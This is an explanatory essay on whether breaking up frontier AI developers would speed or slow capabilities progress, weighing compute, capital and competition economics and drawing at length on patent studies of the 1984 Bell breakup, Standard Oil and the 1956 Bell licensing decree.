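# Would breaking up frontier AI developers speed up or slow down capabilities progress?

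## What a breakup would change, and how AI progress is made

A breakup is a legally imposed division of one company into separately owned companies. American antitrust law has produced only a few large breakups, including those of Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Some politicians and legal scholars now want to break up frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. People disagree about how this would affect capabilities progress, the rate at which the best available models become able to do more, and supporters of the same breakup sometimes hope for opposite effects.

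Some supporters of a breakup want to restore innovation. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, calls competition a critical driver of long-term innovation and wants to separate the layers of the AI industry from one another. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the breakup of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025), but his worries are wider and include superintelligent AI. Others would welcome slower progress, which a breakup could bring because a laboratory that lost a rich parent company would have less money and computing power. But people who also fear the technology may expect a breakup to intensify race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster or spend less on safety than each would alone.

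*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the answer depends on whether a breakup splits companies within a stage of production or separates one stage from another. It considers AI easiest to slow when companies at the same stage have merged and companies at different stages remain separate. Each supplier in the chain could then hold back the others, which would have no competing supplier to turn to. AI Impacts is unsure whether developers' incentives amount to a race, but thinks that just believing in one might speed them up.

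### The companies at the frontier

As of December 2026, three American companies build the strongest publicly available models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). In May, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) named the same three as the dominant builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build their products.

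Their owners differ but overlap. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Microsoft took a 27 percent stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), though that figure predates OpenAI's 2026 funding round. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that after the offering Amazon and Google would own those shares of the company, generally without votes. It also reports that a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the voting power. Google also owns another leading laboratory outright.

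Behind these three are Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is part of Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each of the five was using at the end of 2025. It gives the figures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity.

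| Developer | Who controls it | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, with 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Founders' company, alongside a trust | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |

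Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. How far they trail depends on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 on the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. These firms achieve this with little revenue, as China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

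### What goes into a better model

The most expensive input is computing power. It made up 57 to 70 percent of all spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, Epoch AI finds. Only part of this is research compute, which is used for experiments and training rather than serving customers. At OpenAI, the split was roughly even in 2025. Most of its research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs, so a successor (a company left by a breakup) with fewer chips would probably have to test fewer ideas.

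It might be able to rent more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. They also point to the power law relating capability to training compute. If, for illustration, a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, then ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the error, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is not hopelessly far behind. Their example is DeepSeek's V3 of late 2024, which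 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. V3's final training cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

Critics object that the $5 million figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI has such costs too, and that anyone can now copy the method. The reply is fair, but it depends on spillovers, which are useful knowledge that reaches other firms without their paying its full cost. Firms that rely partly on a leader's discoveries may slow down when the leader does.

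Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more and more human text. Much of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Good problems, and virtual environments to solve them in, are now the scarce training material. Goldstein and Salib consider user data irrelevant to a first approximation, though they say it might matter again for work such as an electrician's, which a model may have to learn on site. If they are right, a company that lost half its customers in a breakup would lose revenue but not much training material.

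Skilled researchers are also scarce, but AI now does part of their work, so compute has become a partial substitute for staff. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. METR, which evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic that same month and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to a summary by Globaia. This is a subjective estimate about one laboratory, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, it is hard to predict how much losing half of any one input would slow a developer.

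All of this needs capital. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion by the time it filed to go public. To meet those commitments, it depends on future revenue and investors' continued confidence. A breakup that frightened investors could therefore slow a developer even if the developer kept all its chips.

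Some of these inputs are much easier to divide than others. A court can give both successors copies of the parent company's code, model weights and training environments, but it cannot copy chips or researchers. On the first day after a breakup, each successor might have all of the parent's knowledge but only half of its chips and researchers. Later, the two would begin spending money to discover the same things separately. Economists call this duplication, and it is wasteful only to the extent that the two teams try the same ideas.

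### Horizontal and vertical breakups

A horizontal breakup divides a company into competing companies that do the same thing. Splitting OpenAI into two laboratories, each with its own researchers and copy of the models, would be an example. A vertical breakup separates a company's stages of production. Google rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Search and Gmail, so an order to separate its cloud business from Google DeepMind would be vertical.

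Sitaraman distinguishes four such stages: chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. The usual legal term for keeping them apart is structural separation. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several versions, including bans on cloud companies operating in the foundation model market and on chip designers investing in AI developers. These would affect different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power and have no large cloud business to detach, so in practice the bans would mainly affect their funding and contracts. A rule keeping model developers out of applications, however, would affect products such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose something milder than either kind of breakup, a duty on model providers not to discriminate against customers who compete with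 them.

A horizontal breakup splits up the research team and its chips. A vertical breakup can keep the team together, but it affects research by changing the price of compute and how much money is available to buy it.

### Three outcomes

"AI progress" can mean how fast the best model anywhere improves, how fast each successor company advances, or how much the number of developers near the frontier grows. A breakup can increase one of these while decreasing another.

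The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it a convenient measure of the best model. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In a hypothetical case, a leader scores 170 and its one rival 167, and both gain 14 points a year. A court then splits the leader in two, and each successor starts at 170 but gains only 10 points a year. The rival catches up after nine months and then has the best model, which stays 3 points below where the undivided leader would have been. After two years, the rival scores 195 and each successor 190, while the undivided leader would have scored 198.

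The best model anywhere has lost 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress, and the loss never grows. The successors lose another 4 points every year. If "near the frontier" means within five points of the best model, the number of developers near the frontier rises from two to three, then drops to one after the second year.

These numbers are invented, but in general the loss at the frontier cannot exceed the runner-up's lag, as long as the runner-up keeps its pace. Real lags have been short. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Arena's ratings in March 2026 were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. Under the chess rating formula that Arena's scale borrows, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time.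 The argument is weakest in assuming that the runner-up keeps its pace, since it might slow down without a leader to learn from, or speed up because it now sees a chance to win.

### Arrow and Schumpeter

Economists have argued for decades over whether dominant firms innovate more or less than others. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason why they might innovate less, known as the replacement effect. A monopolist that makes $100 million a year from an old product and could make $150 million from a better one would gain only $50 million a year by inventing it. A newcomer with no old product would gain the whole $150 million, so a research program that costs $80 million a year is worthwhile for the newcomer but not for the monopolist. Schnitzer and Watzinger, two economists who have studied AT&T, give the example of its Bell Laboratories, which developed an answering machine in 1934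 that management withheld for fear that people would make fewer calls.

The argument holds only if the newcomer can keep much of the value of its invention (what economists call appropriability) and the dominant firm feels safe from rivals. If a rival is about to launch a better product, the dominant firm will lose its old profits whatever it does. AI developers do not look safe at present. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at an eighth of the price per input token of o3, its own less capable model. Google is a better candidate for Arrow's effect. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Google may have held back to protect its search business, but ordinary corporate slowness could also explain why it fell behind.

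Joseph Schumpeter argued the opposite in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He held that large firms with some market power have the profits to pay for research and can survive its failures, and that the prospect of a temporary monopoly makes the expense worthwhile. This argument fits the high costs of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has attributed the small number of model developers to the large costs of development, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. But much of the money at OpenAI and Anthropic has come from investors who expect profits later, rather than from monopoly profits already earned.

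Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, Goldstein and Salib describe a "sweet spot" in which firms face enough rivals to push them to innovate, but not so many that innovation becomes unprofitable. They suggest that the market, with about four firms at the frontier and low-cost followers some months behind, might be close to this spot, but they do not measure it. They also leave vertical integration out of their analysis, so they disagree with Sitaraman less than it seems. Sitaraman also finds the model layer more competitive than chips or cloud computing, and places the monopolies and oligopolies in those two layers.

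Breaking up a firm that dominates its market can remove a large replacement effect, which is the firm's weaker incentive to develop products that would displace its own. Frontier AI developers already compete with several close rivals, so a breakup would remove less of this effect, and the loss of scale would matter more. This is a stronger argument against horizontal breakups than against vertical ones.

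### How economists measure the effect of a breakup

Economists cannot tell from theory how large either effect is, so they study past breakups. These are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that was not affected. If patents in the affected fields rise from 100 to 140 a year while those in the comparison fields rise from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is 40 minus 20, or 20 patents a year. Schnitzer and Watzinger compared technologies in which Bell was active with similar ones in which it was not. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Similar trends beforehand make that assumption more believable but cannot prove it, since something else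 may affect the first group at the same time as the event.

When no single unaffected case is a good comparison, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected cases. They choose the weights so that the average tracks the affected case closely before the event, and the gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a blend of roughly 85 percent Catalonia and 15 percent Madrid. Researchers can check a result by running the same procedure on unaffected places. If gaps of the same size appear there too, the result is weak evidence of an effect.

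Either method would be hard to apply to a breakup among today's AI developers. There are few of them, and splitting one would change the prospects of all the others, leaving no unaffected group to compare against.

Most of the historical studies measure innovation by counting patents, but a patent may cover a transistor or a trivial variation. Firms keep many inventions secret, and some file patents mainly to hold off lawsuits. A breakup can also raise the count without increasing invention, if independent companies patent things that a single firm would have kept secret. Economists partly correct for quality by counting how often later patents cite each one, and Schnitzer and Watzinger separately check the most-cited tenth. But citations take years to accumulate and don't cover unpatented inventions. That gap is large in AI because developers keep many of their training methods secret. Benchmark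 scores measure their models' capabilities more directly.

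## The Bell System breakup of 1984

Until 1984, most Americans made telephone calls through the Bell System, a monopoly owned by AT&T. AT&T also owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor, and many people feared that a breakup would ruin the laboratory. Economists have since estimated how the breakup affected invention at Bell and at other companies. Their work is some of the best evidence on how innovation changes when a government breaks up a technological leader.

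### What Bell owned and how it kept rivals out

AT&T owned businesses at every stage of telephone service. Its 22 local operating companies provided more than 85 percent of local service, AT&T Long Lines had about 85 percent of the long-distance market, and Western Electric had 82 percent of the telephone equipment market. In 1974 the Bell System employed a million people. Its revenue equaled 1.7 percent of American GDP, a larger share than Apple's or Alphabet's in 2020 (Watzinger and Schnitzer, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, 2022).

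Bell Laboratories worked for all of these businesses and spent about 90 percent of its budget on developing products. The rest went to research, some of it with no commercial purpose in view. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report to Congress, *Information Technology R&D*, each local company gave AT&T up to 2.5 percent of its revenue for technical and administrative services. AT&T put about 30 percent of that money into research, along with a contribution from Long Lines. This worked like a small tax on telephone calls, and the money came in every year whether or not the research led to anything AT&T could sell.

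Competitors complained that Bell used its local networks against them. A new long-distance company could build links between cities but needed Bell's local lines to reach homes, and telephone makers had to connect their products to the same lines. Economists call such a network a bottleneck, or essential facility, because other firms cannot do business without it and cannot realistically build their own. The Department of Justice accused Bell of refusing to connect competitors and of buying most of its equipment from Western Electric.

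Bell's reason for turning away companies willing to pay for access is less obvious. One explanation is that regulators limited what it could earn from local service, so it gained more by keeping the less regulated businesses to itself. Western Electric could also overcharge the local companies, which could then ask regulators for higher telephone rates. Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues write in *Efficiency and Productivity* that the idea that Bell's structure led to excessive equipment costs was an important part of the government's case. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's motive debatable, since the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was supposed to prevent such conduct.

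### From the lawsuit to the division

The Department of Justice sued AT&T on November 20, 1974, and the trial began in 1981. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, resisted and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs." AT&T agreed to a breakup on January 8, 1982. Judge Harold Greene approved the agreement that August, and it took effect on January 1, 1984.

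| Part of Bell | Business | Owner after the breakup |
|---|---|---|
| Local operating companies | Local telephone service | Seven new regional companies |
| Long Lines | Long-distance service | AT&T |
| Western Electric | Telephone equipment | AT&T |
| Bell Laboratories | Research and development | AT&T, except for about 3,000 staff who moved to the regional companies' joint laboratory |

The regional companies, nicknamed the Baby Bells, had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. AT&T was no longer bound by a 1956 court decree that had kept it out of computing and made it license its patents to anyone who asked. It still had to license its existing patents, and any it received over the next five years, to its former local companies.

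The breakup was almost entirely vertical. The settlement split local service among seven companies, but each kept its monopoly in its own territory, so they did not compete for local callers. After the breakup, the companies that owned the local lines no longer had a long-distance service or an equipment factory to protect.

### What changed in the market

The local companies soon began buying equipment from other manufacturers. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, according to figures Watzinger and Schnitzer cite from the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes. Between 1982 and 1987, the number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403. Crandall and colleagues report that the real price of digital switches, the machines that route calls, was falling about twice as fast as before the breakup.

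The effect on long distance was slower but larger. Rivals had been able to enter that market since 1970, yet AT&T still held 92 percent of it in 1983, according to Datta, in *Divestiture and its implications for innovation and productivity growth in U.S. telecommunications*. Rivals had gained little because Bell controlled the local lines they needed. After the breakup gave them equal access to those lines, AT&T's share fell from 90 percent in 1984 to less than 45 percent in 1997.

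Some markets opened without a breakup. After 1976, businesses could buy their office switchboards from other manufacturers. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that AT&T's share of those sales fell from 100 percent to 24 percent in eight years, nearly all of them before the breakup. Rules could open a market where the public chose the equipment, but they did much less where the buyer was one of Bell's own local companies, which had strong reasons to favor Western Electric.

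### The effect on invention

In theory, the breakup could have either increased or reduced invention. Other companies could now hope to sell what they invented, and AT&T had to improve its products or lose customers. But competition leaves each firm with fewer customers to spread the cost of research across. Suppose an invention costs $60 million and saves $1 per customer. A monopolist with 80 million customers would pay for it, but a company with half as many would not. Bell's researchers might also learn less about practical problems once the engineers who ran the local networks worked for other companies.

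To find out which effects were stronger, Watzinger and Schnitzer used difference-in-differences to compare telephone-related technologies with similar ones. Patent offices sort inventions into narrow technology groups, such as data-switching networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a group as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974. They compared the 232 affected groups with 6,144 others in the same 75 subclasses. In the subclass for transmitting digital information, for example, data switching counted as affected because Bell had 22 patents there, while cryptography, where Bell had one, served as a comparison.

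Patenting in the two sets of technologies followed nearly the same path through the 1970s and diverged after the 1982 settlement. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the affected technologies than expected from the comparison set. That is 14.2 more patents a year in each of the 75 subclasses, or about 1,065 a year altogether, equal to 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors at the time.

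| Outcome, 1982–1990 | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patents in affected technologies | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| The same, leaving out Bell's patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Patents by Bell's successors, per year | −107 | −148 to −67 |
| Highly cited patents by Bell's successors, per year | +15.8 | 12.7 to 18.9 |
| Variety of inventions, leaving out Bell's patents | +8.9% | 3.9% to 14.9% |

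Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the breakup's effect on patenting by comparing Bell's successors, including AT&T, with a "synthetic Bell", a weighted average of IBM (49 percent), Kodak (40 percent) and General Electric (11 percent). Together, the successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a difference equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. However, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked among the most-cited tenth in their field, a category in which Bell had previously averaged 42.5 a year. The lost patents seem to have been mainly for minor inventions.

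Other companies more than made up for the drop. Firms that had patented before 1981 accounted for 63 percent of the increase, and firms that already held patents in the same subclass accounted for just over half. These companies already had the skills to invent for the telephone network, and the breakup gave them customers.

Patents also covered a wider range of technologies after the breakup. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of the finest subdivisions in the patent system received at least one patent each year. The count rose by 8.9 percent among companies other than Bell, and by 7.0 percent with Bell's patents included. New patents in these fields also cited Bell's work about a quarter less often. This is evidence against the worry that a breakup only leads to duplication.

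Some of the gains went abroad. When the economists included foreign inventors, their estimate of the increase in patents rose to 22 percent, and Japanese inventors accounted for 41 percent of that increase. They left these patents out of their main estimate because a foreign company might have been registering technology it already used at home. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988. A breakup can therefore speed up innovation in an industry while weakening the country's producers.

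### How reliable the estimates are

IBM is an awkward choice for half of a synthetic Bell. The government had also been trying to break up IBM, and it dropped that case the day it announced the AT&T settlement. Watzinger and Schnitzer consider IBM a plausible match because it had faced a similar threat, but that threat ended just as the comparison begins. If relief led IBM to invest more and file more patents, the synthetic Bell has too many patents and the 24 percent estimate overstates the drop. A related method that combines IBM with Kodak alone estimates a loss of 196 patents a year instead of 107. Bell's patenting probably did fall, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

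The 19 percent estimate does not depend on the synthetic Bell, but IBM could still affect it. IBM worked on semiconductors and data processing, so any extra patents it filed in those fields would count toward the gains of companies other than Bell. Excluding semiconductor devices reduces the estimate to 15 percent.

Companies might also have patented more without inventing more. In 1982 the United States created a new appeals court for patent cases, which may have made patents more attractive. The court would have affected the comparison technologies too, so it can explain the result only if companies in telephone-related fields responded more strongly. Competition could have made them do so, because companies with more rivals have more reason to protect their ideas.

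Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore looked at research spending. In a sample of 78 companies that excluded Bell's, research and development spending as a share of sales rose 1.6 percentage points more in telecommunications than in related industries, an increase of about 28 percent. When they adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the estimate fell to 1.1 points and its confidence interval just included zero. The spending figures support a real increase in invention, but they are less conclusive than the patent counts.

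Some of the estimated increase may be due to deregulation rather than the breakup. The FCC's 1980 Computer II decision loosened rules on data services and equipment sales, and the Supreme Court opened the way to more software patents in 1981. The estimated increase is still 16.1 percent when software and data-processing patents are excluded, but excluding them does not account for Computer II's deregulation of ordinary telephone sales.

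The choice of patent classification matters more. Under the older American system, with the same threshold of five Bell patents, the estimated effect is close to zero. The effect is positive again at lower thresholds, so this does not overturn the finding, but the 19 percent figure is less exact than it looks.

The quality of Bell's later patents is similarly uncertain. Citations suggest that its successors produced more important inventions, but a measure based on stock prices shows 22 fewer top patents a year. Both measures are biased. More patenting in Bell's fields creates more opportunities to cite Bell, while new competition would make a Bell patent less profitable even if the invention were just as good.

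Patent counts also don't measure how quickly people get to use an invention, so they miss what the public gained when companies stopped delaying products. Schnitzer and Watzinger point out that Finns could buy cell phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies. Customers also waited seven decades for AT&T to offer a telephone in any color but black.

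It also misses most of the possible damage to basic research. Bell Laboratories published about 2,000 scientific papers a year, many on questions with no obvious product in view. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that work done there from 1982 to 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honor in computing. Good research therefore continued for a while, but two of those years came before the breakup, and most of the winners had joined before it.

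### Bell Laboratories after the breakup

The government's negotiators knew that pure research might suffer. They accepted the risk because they expected competition to produce far more innovation than Bell Labs would lose, according to a summary quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment. Judge Greene expected no loss, because he thought contact with AT&T's factories and long-distance network would keep giving the researchers useful problems.

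Bell Laboratories lost about 7,000 of its roughly 25,000 employees. Some 3,000 went to Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore, which the seven regional companies owned together. Computer II, rather than the antitrust settlement, caused the other 4,000 to move to an AT&T subsidiary that sold computers and telephone equipment. With 18,000 people left, Bell Laboratories was about as large as it had been in 1978.

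Separating colleagues also made it harder to share results. In May 1984 Physics Today described a project whose researchers now worked for different employers. Bellcore wanted to publish the findings immediately, but AT&T wanted to apply for patents first, so Bellcore had to wait. AT&T had recently regained the right to refuse licenses, which gave it a new reason to be careful about what it published.

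The local companies stopped paying for AT&T's research, so AT&T had to fund it from its remaining businesses. Even so, its research and development budget grew from about $2 billion at the time of the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a magazine article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, and basic research still received about a tenth of Bell Labs' budget. The president of Bell Labs said that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster. Datta confirms that AT&T's research spending rose even after adjusting for inflation, but finds that its average productivity from 1985 to 1994 was lower than in the previous two decades.

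The number of researchers rose as well. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) cites Michael Noll's counts for all the companies that came out of Bell, which together had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Their spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. Consumer prices nearly doubled over that period, so unless Noll had already adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly changed.

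In September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split up again, this time voluntarily. Most of Bell Laboratories went to an equipment company that became Lucent in 1996, while about a quarter of the researchers formed the new AT&T Labs. Bellcore's owners also decided to sell it. Hoke explains in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that they had begun to compete with one another and were less willing to share research.

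The worst cuts came when the telecommunications industry slumped after 2000. By October 2001 Bell Laboratories had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Only about 60 people still did basic research in the physical sciences, compared with 300 to 400 in the late 1970s. Lucent had also spun off its chip business, partly so that the new company could sell more easily to Lucent's competitors. The spin-off took about a third of the physics group.

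Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) reports that former employees were calling basic physics at Bell Laboratories dead. Nokia now owns the laboratory. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* reports that Marcus Weldon, its president until 2021, believes Nokia has cut the staff to nearly half of the 1,200 who worked there during his tenure. Nokia says the laboratory remains deeply important to the company.

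This history does not show that the 1984 breakup destroyed Bell Laboratories. Bell's former companies employed more researchers in 1997 than before the breakup, and the deepest cuts followed Lucent's troubles in 2001. IBM also cut its basic physics research, and laboratories at Xerox and General Electric shrank, although none of those companies had been broken up. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* describes the turn toward applied work in the 1990s as a renaissance.

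The breakup ended the arrangement that had protected long-term research. AT&T now competed with long-distance companies that had no comparable laboratory to pay for, so spending on distant goals put it at a disadvantage. The National Research Council traces the start of the decline in long-term research to this change. A company can respond to competition by spending more on research but expecting results sooner. One veteran physicist complained to Physics Today in 2001 that researchers no longer had time for work "with much more than a five-minute horizon."

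The breakup therefore probably weakened basic research at Bell, though later events did more damage. The effect on later inventions is unknown. A patent study that stops in 1990 cannot show whether less physics research in 1990 led to fewer inventions in 2005.

### Standard Oil

To see whether Bell was an exception, Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. Standard Oil dominated the industry by controlling pipelines and making exclusive deals with railroads, which left other producers and refiners without a good way to move their oil. After the courts divided it into 34 companies, patents in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9 percent relative to similar technologies (95 percent interval of 5.3 to 24.6 percent), or about 1,555 additional patents a year.

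The evidence from Standard Oil is weaker than that from Bell. Patent records from before 1910 mostly lack company names, so the economists could not tell which technologies Standard Oil had worked on. They chose technologies in which a patent from the 1930s had "oil" in its title or its owner's name. A field was therefore more likely to be chosen if oil companies became inventive in it after 1911, whatever the cause. The spread of the car also raised demand for gasoline in these years, which would have encouraged invention no matter who owned the oil companies.

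Watzinger and Schnitzer answer that it would be quite a coincidence if unrelated events had raised patenting just after both breakups. They acknowledge that there have been too few breakups in American history to test this.

### What carries over to AI

Bell's local lines and Standard Oil's pipelines were both bottlenecks, and capable companies were ready to compete once they had access. Schnitzer and Watzinger think a breakup of today's technology companies could bring similar gains if the same conditions hold. Splitting OpenAI into two competing laboratories would not meet them, because Anthropic and Google can reach customers without anything OpenAI controls. A vertical breakup is a closer parallel, because some AI developers rent computing power from companies that also compete with them. But unlike Bell's rivals, these developers can choose between several suppliers.

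The Bell case is also a poor guide to the effects of splitting a research team, because AT&T kept most of Bell Laboratories together. Even so, the successors' patenting fell by about a quarter. The industry as a whole advanced because the breakup let other companies sell to the telephone network. The leading AI developers already sell competing models to the public, so breaking them up would add less competition than the Bell breakup did, unless it gave developers access to something they currently cannot get, such as chips, computing power or customers.

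## The 1956 Bell decree: opening patents without a breakup

The 1984 breakup was the government's second attempt to divide the Bell System. The first ended in 1956 with a court order that left Bell whole but made it share its patents. This is known as compulsory licensing, in which a patent owner must let others use its patents, free or at a set price. A breakup can change both who can use a leader's knowledge and who can sell to its customers, and the 1956 case helps separate these two effects.

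### A lawsuit that left Bell whole

The Department of Justice sued on January 14, 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric, which made Bell's equipment, from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable rates.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department resisted a breakup. Bell Laboratories had helped develop radar during the Second World War, and it ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The case paused during the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the attorney general invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury." Bell offered to license its patents. As a settlement took shape in early 1954, AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent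 relative to other companies in the Dow Jones index, so investors seem to have considered licensing a small concession for avoiding a breakup.

Under the decree of January 24, 1956, Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. These made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that Bell also agreed to sell Westrex, a small subsidiary that made sound equipment for films. Bell kept Western Electric, and Bell's local telephone companies could keep buying from Western Electric. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit."

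### What other inventors did with the patents

Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to find out whether anyone used the free patents. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when those are free to use. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners. Each match was from the same year and technology class as the Bell patent and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate until 1954. They then cited Bell's patents more often until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

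From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of about 0.135 times a year. The economists estimate that the figure would have been 0.115 without the decree, so follow-on invention, measured by citations, rose by 17 percent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 additional citations over those six years.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, put the increase at only 7 percent. In the published article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) still report a lasting increase. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, repeated the published analysis without Bell's transistor patents and again found an increase of about 17 percent.

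General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. They did not cite Bell's patents more often afterward, which makes a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies an unlikely explanation for the result.

Young and small inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Watzinger and colleagues counted a company or individual as young and small if it had started patenting less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Follow-on invention rose by 32 percent in this group and by about 6 percent among everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales, with lower rates for companies that offered patents of their own in return, and a new company had few to offer. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not drive the increase, since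 their citations to Bell's patents fell.

Bell also built on its own patents less often, but this offset less than a third of the gain elsewhere. Its laboratories grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965 and shifted toward telecommunications, the only business the decree left open to Bell.

Watzinger and colleagues also estimate that total patenting rose by about 25 percent in narrow fields containing at least one of the free patents, and that it kept rising after 1960. This evidence is weaker because those fields were already more than four times as active as fields without Bell patents, so a general boom in patenting would have added more patents there anyway.

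### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

The government had sued over telephone equipment, and about 42 percent of Bell's patents related to that industry. Yet nearly all the additional citations came from inventions for other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars.

Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to Bell's control over customers, which the decree left in place. A witness told Congress that independent manufacturers could now use the patents but had "no market in which you can sell the product." Bell had no such control outside telecommunications, and the decree barred it from entering other markets.

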